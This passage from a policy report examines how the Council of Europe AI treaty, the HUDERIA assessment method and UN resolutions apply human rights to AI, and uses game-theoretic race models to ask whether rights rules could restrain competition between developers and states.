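| Assessment before and during use | To find out whom a system may harm | To find dangerous capabilities before a system escapes control |
| Compulsory disclosure | To let people challenge decisions about them | To let authorities respond to a danger in time |
| Legal liability | To get compensation for victims | To deter reckless development |
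| Bans | To stop mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing | To stop superintelligence, or AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |

A law designed to prevent catastrophic risk can fail to protect human rights, and vice versa. Licensing only the most powerful models would not have covered SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. A rights assessment that checked only for discrimination could approve a model that would help anyone make a biological weapon. The two aims could also conflict over disclosure, since people affected by an AI system need to know how it works, but a full account of a model's dangerous capabilities might help somebody use them.

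## The treaty and the UN instruments that apply rights to AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which also covers democracy and the rule of law, is the only treaty written specifically to apply human rights to AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. The United Nations has produced a resolution, a political agreement, a forum for talks and a panel of scientists. These involve many more countries but impose no legal obligations on them.

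### Whom the Framework Convention binds

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) aims to make activities throughout the life of an AI system "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It binds only the parties that ratify it, and it creates no new human rights. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes the treaty as a way of applying each party's existing obligations to AI. The report is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

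Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, but China, India and Brazil did not. Those three can join the treaty only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

Public bodies have the clearest duties. Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to any private firm acting on their behalf. The treaty would still apply if a city hired a company to run its welfare-fraud software.

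For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires governments to "address" the risks from private AI and to declare how they will do it. A government can either apply the treaty's main chapters to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation, and voluntary measures can count. A government could therefore rely largely on a code of conduct that companies had agreed to follow, as long as it still met its other human-rights obligations. It can also change its declaration at any time.

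Three parties or signatories have made declarations so far. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies in full, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU by implementing the EU AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. The declaration makes the treaty's protection against companies in Europe depend largely on an ordinary law that the EU can amend. Two months later, the EU postponed most of that law's high-risk rules.

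CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which governments negotiated it. American negotiators had pressed for a treaty that would cover private companies only where a state opted in. The compromise helped secure an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty.

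### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three large exclusions, all in areas where states or companies compete hardest.

The treaty does not cover matters of national defence, which are outside the Council of Europe's remit. Governments also do not have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law, including the usual human-rights test, which the explanatory report restates. The treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, so it would apply to a police force that scanned shoppers' faces for wanted thieves. But governments often disagree with their critics about what counts as national security, and the treaty does not appoint anyone to decide.

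Of the treaty's exclusions, the one for research matters most to AI laboratories. The treaty does not apply to systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore spend a year rushing to train a more capable model without the treaty applying. Once the laboratory released the model, the treaty would in principle apply to its design and development too.

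The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the exception for testing is important. A test that can reach another company's computers can also reach the personal data on them, so a government that had ratified the treaty could hardly treat it as exempt. It is less clear how the treaty applies to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff, because the treaty does not define "made available for use".

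Governments must exchange useful information about serious risks "as appropriate", even for exempt research. This duty is weak, but it is one of the few in the treaty that could help rival states learn about a danger before a product reaches the public.

### Remedies for people and duties to manage risk

Articles 14 and 15 address the lack of information that made SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, so hard to challenge. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the system is documented and that the bodies entitled to see the information receive it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also receive enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. People dealing with a chatbot should normally be told that it is not human.

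These provisions go further than the EU AI Act in one respect, because they cover challenges to "the use of the system itself", where relevant, as well as to a single decision. Someone who received the correct result could in principle still argue that the city should not have used the software.

The wording leaves governments much room, however. They must provide remedies only "to the extent" that their other international obligations require. Each government decides what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision. It can also withhold information for reasons such as public order and security, and could use that exception to defend keeping a system like SyRI secret. Like the EU AI Act, the treaty might not cover such a system, because the treaty's explanatory report contrasts AI with simpler programs that only follow rules written by people.

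The treaty is also partly risk-based. Under Article 1(2), governments must grade their measures according to the "severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 applies the same standard to risk management, requiring governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and consultation with the people whose rights are at stake.

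The European law and the European treaty both use the severity and probability of a risk to decide how much a government or company must do, so it is misleading to contrast them sharply as one based on risk and the other on rights. But under Article 21, the treaty cannot limit rights that people already have. If a city wrongly accused a claimant, she could still rely on her right to private life even if the government had graded the software as low-risk.

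The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Article 16(4) requires each government to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses that the government itself considers incompatible with human rights. The explanatory report advises considering a ban only where the risk is unacceptable, and reviewing any ban in case the risk later falls. A government that wants to track protesters with facial recognition would have to assess the need for a ban only if it concluded that its own practice was incompatible with human rights.

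### Who would check

Each party must give one or more national bodies the independence, powers and money to oversee compliance. The parties meet in a Conference, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and propose amendments. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The Conference cannot fine anyone, and no international court hears complaints under the treaty. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave with three to four months' notice. A federal country can also reserve the right to limit its commitments to match how it divides powers between its central government and its states or provinces, provided the treaty applies to the central government. If the United States ever ratified on those terms, the treaty might well not cover a city police department's cameras.

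The treaty may have more effect through the European Court of Human Rights. The court applies only the older European Convention, but its judges often consult other treaties to interpret it. In a 2008 case about a Turkish trade union, they took account of treaty provisions that Turkey had not accepted. They could similarly treat the AI treaty as evidence of what European states now regard as adequate safeguards. That would help people in countries such as the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, but not people in the United States.

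### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Some websites wrongly report that it entered into force in 2025.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania signed on 15 June, the treaty had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed only the EU's ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Even if four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified in December, the treaty could not have taken effect before April 2027.

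The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will most likely have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Until then, a signature mainly obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

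### How HUDERIA assesses a system

The treaty requires governments to assess risks but does not give them a method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) provides one for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was developed from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. This guidance is voluntary, even for countries that have ratified the treaty.

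Suppose the city used HUDERIA before buying the fraud software. Its staff would begin with a context-based risk analysis. They would describe the software's purpose, its data and the people it might affect, and look for warning signs such as a history of discrimination in welfare investigations. They would also ask whether existing methods could do the job better, and whether the city had the staff to supervise the software. They could stop there if the likely effects on rights were trivial. They could also stop if they decided the software was incompatible with human rights, in which case the city would not buy it.

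Otherwise, the staff might consult people who receive benefits, especially those with little influence over the decision. Under HUDERIA, assessors should also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. An official who has never missed a rent payment may underestimate how much a month without benefits would harm a family.

The fuller assessment below uses four variables. The figures come from an invented example in which a city screens 10,000 people and wrongly stops the benefits of 2% of them.

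| Variable | What the assessors ask | The city's fraud software |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious is the harm, and who would suffer most? | A family without savings may be unable to pay the rent |
| Scope | How many people would it affect, and for how long? | About 200 people, or more if other agencies act on the same flags |
| Reversibility | Can those affected return to their earlier position? | The city can repay the money but may be unable to undo an eviction |
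| Probability | How likely is the harm? | 2% for each person screened |

Finally, the staff draw up a plan to prevent or reduce the harm and, where appropriate, to give people a remedy. The city might keep paying benefits until an official has checked each flag. Staff would repeat the assessment as the software or its surroundings changed.

HUDERIA improves on simply multiplying probability by severity in two ways. It assesses reversibility separately, so a harm that is hard to undo, such as an eviction, is not obscured by an average. It also suggests considering slight effects on many people as well as grave effects on a few. A police force using HUDERIA would at least have to consider everyone its cameras scanned, whom the Court of Appeal left out of the balance in *Bridges*.

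HUDERIA's weakness is that the people who want the system can control much of the assessment. The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team decide how to combine the four variables. Users can also reorder or skip steps, and consultation is optional. A team under pressure to launch could choose the method that gives the most convenient answer, much as Gasiola and colleagues fear companies will do under the EU AI Act. HUDERIA would be more useful if a regulator could reject a poor assessment, but a government would have to grant that power through its own law.

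### Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI without a vote on 6 October 2026. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regions sponsored it. The Council had discussed AI in earlier resolutions on digital technology. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany, a legal scholar and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, describes Resolution 63/15 as the first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights.

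The Council affirmed that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI. It asked states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) adds that states should combat discrimination, make clear who is responsible, and ensure that a person checks any decision involving AI, and that applications that do not respect human rights should be banned.

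The preamble also calls for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to help states and businesses find and deal with harm. It mentions decent working conditions, the environment and languages for which little training data exists. It supports technology transfer and access to open models for developing countries.

A month earlier, Volker Türk had called for international red lines on AI and told the Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A general call to ban AI systems that violate human rights is weaker than red lines because it leaves governments to decide which systems do so, and they can disagree about every difficult case.

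Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups praise the Council for recognising economic and social rights, environmental harm and the concentration of wealth from AI, but regret that it did not sufficiently address surveillance or freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on marginalised groups.

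The omission of surveillance is serious, because human-rights courts have done some of their most useful work on this use of AI. It is also unsurprising, since China is a member of the Council and sponsors who want a text to pass without a vote have good reason to avoid the subjects most likely to force one.

The resolution does not bind states or companies. It will lead to a discussion in the Council in June 2027 and a report from Türk's office a few months later. Lawyers and campaigners can also quote it to governments that let it pass when those governments claim that human-rights law does not apply to AI.

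### The UN's Compact, Dialogue and Scientific Panel

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement, in September 2024. They promised to respect human rights in digital technology and to create two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society. Human rights are one of several topics on its agenda, alongside safety and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries.

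Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. CIVICUS Lens criticises the gaps on military and surveillance uses. The Panel could still help rights lawyers modestly, because a court or regulator judging whether a harm is foreseeable needs evidence from outside the companies. The preamble to Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15 already refers to the Panel's preliminary report and to the first Dialogue, held in 2026.

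The Dialogue cannot impose anything on its participants, so its effect depends largely on who persuades them. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of the next UN Secretary-General is therefore critical. António Guterres, who is stepping down after a decade, has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but his successor may have other priorities.

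### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

The American position has changed sharply. In July 2023 the US ambassador to the Human Rights Council called an earlier resolution on digital technology and AI a step forward, SpaceDaily reported. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus. The resolution asked states not to use AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, still found in *UN* that the resolution relied too heavily on technology to solve social problems and paid too little attention to human rights. In September 2024 the United States signed the Framework Convention.

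In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from the Human Rights Council's work and declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. That September, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

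A reasonable worry behind this position is that governments that use AI to watch dissidents help write the UN's rules and have an interest in weak ones. But this does not explain why the United States has not ratified the Framework Convention, which it negotiated mostly with other democracies and which gives it wide freedom in how it treats private companies. The Trump administration seems to object to international limits in general.

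China takes part more willingly, but it emphasizes the rights of states. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and it asked companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. In 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which also passed by consensus. It signed the Paris declaration and voted for the Scientific Panel.

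China has been more reserved about individual rights. SpaceDaily reported that in 2023 China and India dissociated themselves from the Human Rights Council's resolution, although neither demanded a vote. China's representative said the resolution had "controversial content". Adopting a resolution without a vote, including Resolution 63/15, therefore does not prove that every government agrees with it.

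Chinese officials regard development as a basic human right. Many poorer countries share that view, and it has support in the Covenant on economic and social rights. Patients at a clinic without electricity or computers gain little from a right to contest an algorithm's decisions. But emphasising development and sovereignty also favours claims by governments over claims by individuals. A government can demand chips and models from richer countries in the name of development, then cite sovereignty when its citizens object to how it uses them.

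### What a further ratification could change

If Britain ratified the Framework Convention, the treaty would bind a country that is home to a leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind in London. British officials would have to document and assess the AI systems that public bodies use, and give an independent body the means to check them. Those duties could help someone like Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's software wrongly matched with his brother.

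The effect on Google DeepMind would be much smaller. Britain could choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies and rely heavily on voluntary commitments. The research exemption would cover most of the company's unreleased models, and the treaty would not apply to its work for the armed forces. Its main rivals are in the United States and China, which would have no duties under the treaty unless they ratified it too.

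## How rights rules could change the incentive to race

If Britain ratified the Framework Convention while the United States and China stayed out, the safeguards would burden Britain but not its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why that prospect discourages governments from adopting rights rules and what a rule would have to do to overcome that reluctance.

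### Why rivals cut protections they would rather keep

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep protections for people's rights, such as testing for discrimination before release, or cut them to move faster. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for each developer.

| | B keeps protections | B cuts protections |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps protections | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
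| A cuts protections | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its protections, A gets 4 by cutting its own and only 3 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their protections. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and developers can end up in it even if they both care about rights.

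A developer always gains exactly 1 by cutting corners, so an expected penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice for both developers. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a fine of 5, a 10% chance of getting caught gives an expected penalty of only 0.5, while a 30% chance gives 1.5, which is enough. A regulator can therefore make a rule work by hiring better inspectors as well as by raising fines.

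If a rule binds only A, however, A obeys and gets 1, while B cuts its protections and gets 4. Compared with having no rule, A loses 1 and B gains 2. The people A's systems affect are safer, but A has a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

Those people do not appear in the table, which counts only what the developers gain. Developers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which gives them some reason to be careful. But discrimination and surveillance mostly harm outsiders. The main formal models of the AI race deal with catastrophe, so they probably overestimate how far self-interest would protect other rights.

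### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
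- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

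(s × e)/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ set at 1, the model gives these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity between them increase the danger here, as expected. More surprisingly, information increases it too. When teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it becomes more reckless as its lead narrows. Teams without any information can't respond this way because they can't tell when the race is close.

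Rights rules could weaken the incentive to race without any penalties, by reducing enmity between governments. A government has less to fear from a rival's victory if it trusts the rival to respect people's rights afterwards. A treaty could help build that trust, but only between governments that already believe some of each other's promises.

Later models have qualified the result on information. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, rivals may cut corners after discovering that they are close, but may compete less after discovering a wide gap between them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest capabilities, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

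The disagreement arises because teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's later model can change speed at any time. Real AI companies constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide. Its result favors rights rules, which usually require disclosure. A company can also publish its safeguards and incidents without revealing how close it is to overtaking a rival.

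### What the 2026 models add

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies compete to get ahead, but both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. They race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even without government orders. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. The model is less encouraging about ordinary rights harms, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits, because these do not end a company's profits. But Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took society's losses into account, and legal liability is one way to make them do so.

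Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In a third, "trust" case, both would prefer a joint pause but each worries that the other will carry on. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of catastrophe is rising, but the opinion polls and expert statements they cite are a weak guide to what governments would give up to avoid one.

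*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much restraint by a single company would achieve. In the model, three laboratories compete while AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule limiting the share of computing each spends on research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6%. If one laboratory adopts the same limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance falls to 57%, so acting alone achieves about a quarter of the common rule's reduction in risk.

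Gan took his assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a forecasting group's scenario. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%. In his main model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder.

In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety research instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, it makes development safer without slowing the race. Most rights rules would have a similar effect at best, because they govern what developers do to people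 and not how fast they work.

People may also respond to competition less calmly than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

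The researchers had not planned to test those last two effects, and the 338 people in their main analysis were not running AI companies. Still, the experiment suggests that a heavy penalty may deter a developer less than the arithmetic implies if it sees a rival break the rules without being punished. A regulator may need to show each developer that the other is complying.

### Five ways a rights rule could change the payoffs

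The most direct way to change the incentive to race is a **common floor**, a minimum standard with an expected penalty above 1 for every serious rival. All of them must take part, and each must be able to check on the others. Otherwise, companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls regulatory arbitrage. The same report warns that international coordination limits national sovereignty and can require long negotiations.

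Checking also becomes harder with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing, so each could cheat faster the longer the pause lasts. In his example, both countries have reason to keep the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are.

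Minimum rights standards for the use of AI would be easier to enforce than limits on training in one respect. People who lose a job or a benefit can complain, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a secret training run.

A government can also act alone by setting **conditions for market access**, as the EU AI Act does for foreign companies that sell in the EU. Suppose B would lose EU sales worth 2 if it cut its protections. Against a rival that keeps its protections, B would then get 2 from cutting its own and 3 from keeping them. This works if the market is valuable enough, regulators can detect the violation by examining the product, and the company cannot cheaply make a separate version for other markets.

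**Liability** makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. To win compensation, a victim has to know that an AI system was involved, find a court with jurisdiction over the company and obtain enough evidence to prove the case. If a developer's shortcuts cause damage worth 20 but only one victim in 25 wins compensation, its expected bill is 0.8, and cutting protections is still profitable. Liability is weakest against catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Each developer would then have a financial reason to expose a careless member.

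An outright ban removes an option rather than discouraging it. Developers have less room to choose a convenient estimate of the risk, and rivals can more easily tell whether someone has broken the rule. But a ban needs a precise definition, a means of detection and few exceptions. A ban with an exception for national security may stop a shop from using a surveillance tool while still allowing intelligence services to use it, and they are more likely to be in a race. Governments have also tried banning particular weapons, an area where they most fear that rivals will cheat.

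The remaining way is to **reward developers who comply**. A reward above 1 for keeping protections has the same effect on a developer's choice as a penalty above 1 for cutting them, and it works even if no rule binds the rival. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one such reward, in which businesses that build on an AI model are willing to pay more for a safer one because they bear some of the cost when it is unsafe.

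However, buyers have to be able to tell which developer is safer, and they pay more for a product that respects rights only when violations also harm them. A welfare office that buys fraud-detection software does not lose benefits when the software wrongly accuses someone. It might even prefer a cheaper product that makes more false accusations, unless the law makes respect for rights a condition of the purchase.

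### The argument that winning protects rights

People who care about rights can still raise the strongest objection to all this. It starts from the one-sided rule, under which the country that keeps its protections gets 1 and its rival gets 4. If AI gives the leading country a lasting economic and military advantage, that country will set the terms on which everyone else lives. Democracies violate rights too, but they have courts, elections and newspapers that can expose and correct the violations. A one-party state with a decisive lead might never have to correct its violations. So a democracy that slows down to protect rights at home could end up losing them everywhere.

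There is evidence for some of these premises. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, describes how China has used face recognition and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries. Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can reduce the leading country's risk but raise the world's, because a rival that keeps racing can catch up just when AI is most dangerous.

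Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects several versions of the argument for racing. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to advanced chips and offer other countries the economic benefits if they became democratic. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), concluded that America should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

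The argument is a serious reason not to slow leading laboratories alone, but it supports much less deregulation than Cruz wants. A right to appeal against a wrongful fraud flag takes a welfare office some time and does not help a laboratory in Hangzhou. Many rights rules are like this, and cutting them may bring almost no competitive gain.

The argument also assumes that the winner will still respect rights after winning. A government that controlled AI far more capable than people would have unusual power over its own citizens as well as its rivals, and the courts and elections that justified its lead would have to restrain it. Removing safeguards during the race would make that harder. It is also unclear how much risk of losing control of AI the argument would permit, and a constitution could not protect people living under an AI system that nobody controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple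 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

### How race talk can create a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that talk of a race is dangerous whether or not a race exists, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. They want people to describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation instead. CNAS (2019), a Washington national security think tank, similarly warns that the perception of a race could lead countries to deploy unsafe systems.

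In the original two-player game, talk would make no difference, because each side cuts its protections whatever it expects the other to do. It matters in the trust case that Roussel and colleagues describe. Suppose that cutting protections alone is worth only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers object. If q is the probability that the rival keeps its protections, then

keeping gives 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

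cutting gives 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Each side does better by keeping protections if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will keep them too. At 80% confidence, both keep them. If speeches about winning reduce that confidence to 60%, both cut protections, even though neither has changed what it wants.

Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

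Talk of a race has also served companies that wanted fewer rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". These examples show that companies have a motive to exaggerate the rivalry, though it may still be real.

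Transformer's article goes further and quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". It notes that China's AI+ plan does not mention superintelligence and concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently support his earlier work. It appeared in spring 2026, before China drafted export controls on its largest models and before Chinese companies began building their own versions of Anthropic's Mythos. "Fiction" is now too strong, at least for the companies. But the warning was partly about a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the later events are consistent with that too.

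### Who could enforce a floor

Risse argues that AI regulation can serve human rights only if the regulator has governance reach, technological power and rights commitment. Governance reach is the practical ability to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users of AI. Technological power means that much of the leading research, computing and data is within the regulator's jurisdiction. Rights commitment means that institutions uphold rights even against the interests of the state or the market. In his view, none of the three main powers has more than two of these.

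| | Governance reach | Technological power | Rights commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Strong | Gives way to Communist Party control |
| United States | Weak and fragmented | The strongest | Serious deficits |
| European Union | Partial, mainly through access to its market | Weak | The strongest of the three |

Risse calls this a trilemma, though he accepts that one country could logically have all three. His claim that all three powers have ratified the human-rights framework is less convincing, because China and the United States have each ratified only one of the two Covenants.

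He also overstates how often a regulator needs technological power. The court in The Hague could rule against SyRI because Dutch officials were using it on people in the Netherlands, and it could have done so even if an American company had written the software. For many uses of AI, a government with working courts can already enforce minimum rights standards. But the EU cannot inspect a training run in California merely because the model may later be sold in Paris.

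Between them, the United States and China have jurisdiction over most of the laboratories in the race. Either could impose binding rules on its own companies, but minimum rules for the whole race would need both countries. They share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have much less shared interest in protecting dissidents or migrants from surveillance, so they could agree on rules against catastrophe and leave out those protections. Risse would therefore start with compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, as in aviation, and a few absolute prohibitions, including one on exporting AI for mass surveillance. Much of the pressure for that export ban would have to come from other governments, courts and voters.

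### What would count as evidence of restraint

We need evidence to know whether a rights rule has restrained competition, because a theoretical model can only show that one could. Good evidence would be a case where a state or company gave up or delayed an action that would have benefited it because of a rights rule.

To show restraint, an institution must give up something it would otherwise have done. Signing a treaty, publishing a policy or completing an impact assessment is not enough. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its rules on face recognition and then planned more cameras, so the new rules are evidence of better supervision, not restraint.

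Following a rights rule might mean losing sales, losing a military option or letting a rival gain. A company that abandons a product nobody wanted gives up nothing. The Dutch government gave up a tool it valued because of a rights rule when it lost the SyRI case. This is good evidence that rights can restrain a government, but the government was not competing with anyone to detect welfare fraud, so the case is almost no evidence that rights can restrain a race.

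The cause of a company's restraint is the hardest part to establish. A company may delay a model because of security problems, a shortage of chips or bad publicity, and then present the delay as a matter of principle. Internal documents from before the decision are better evidence than a press release afterwards. It is also better evidence if the company releases a product immediately where no rights rule applies but holds it back where one does, or releases it as soon as a government suspends the rule. Some restraint will leave no record, because a company's lawyers may reject an idea before anyone writes it down.

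Conversely, by the same standard, if a government weakens or postpones a rights rule and gives competition as the reason, that is evidence that the rule gave way to competition. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a company might keep a tool for reading workers' emotions out of Europe because the law forbids it, lose money as a result, and sell the tool in countries without such a law. The rule would have restrained the company in Europe without improving protection for workers elsewhere.

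## Whether rights treaties and weapons bans have restrained states

Governments were joining human-rights treaties decades before anyone proposed applying them to AI, and researchers have studied whether joining changes how a government behaves. Governments have also given up a few weapons on humanitarian grounds. These cases are the closer test of whether rules can restrain a race, because a state that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that kept it.

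### Do states behave better after joining a rights treaty?

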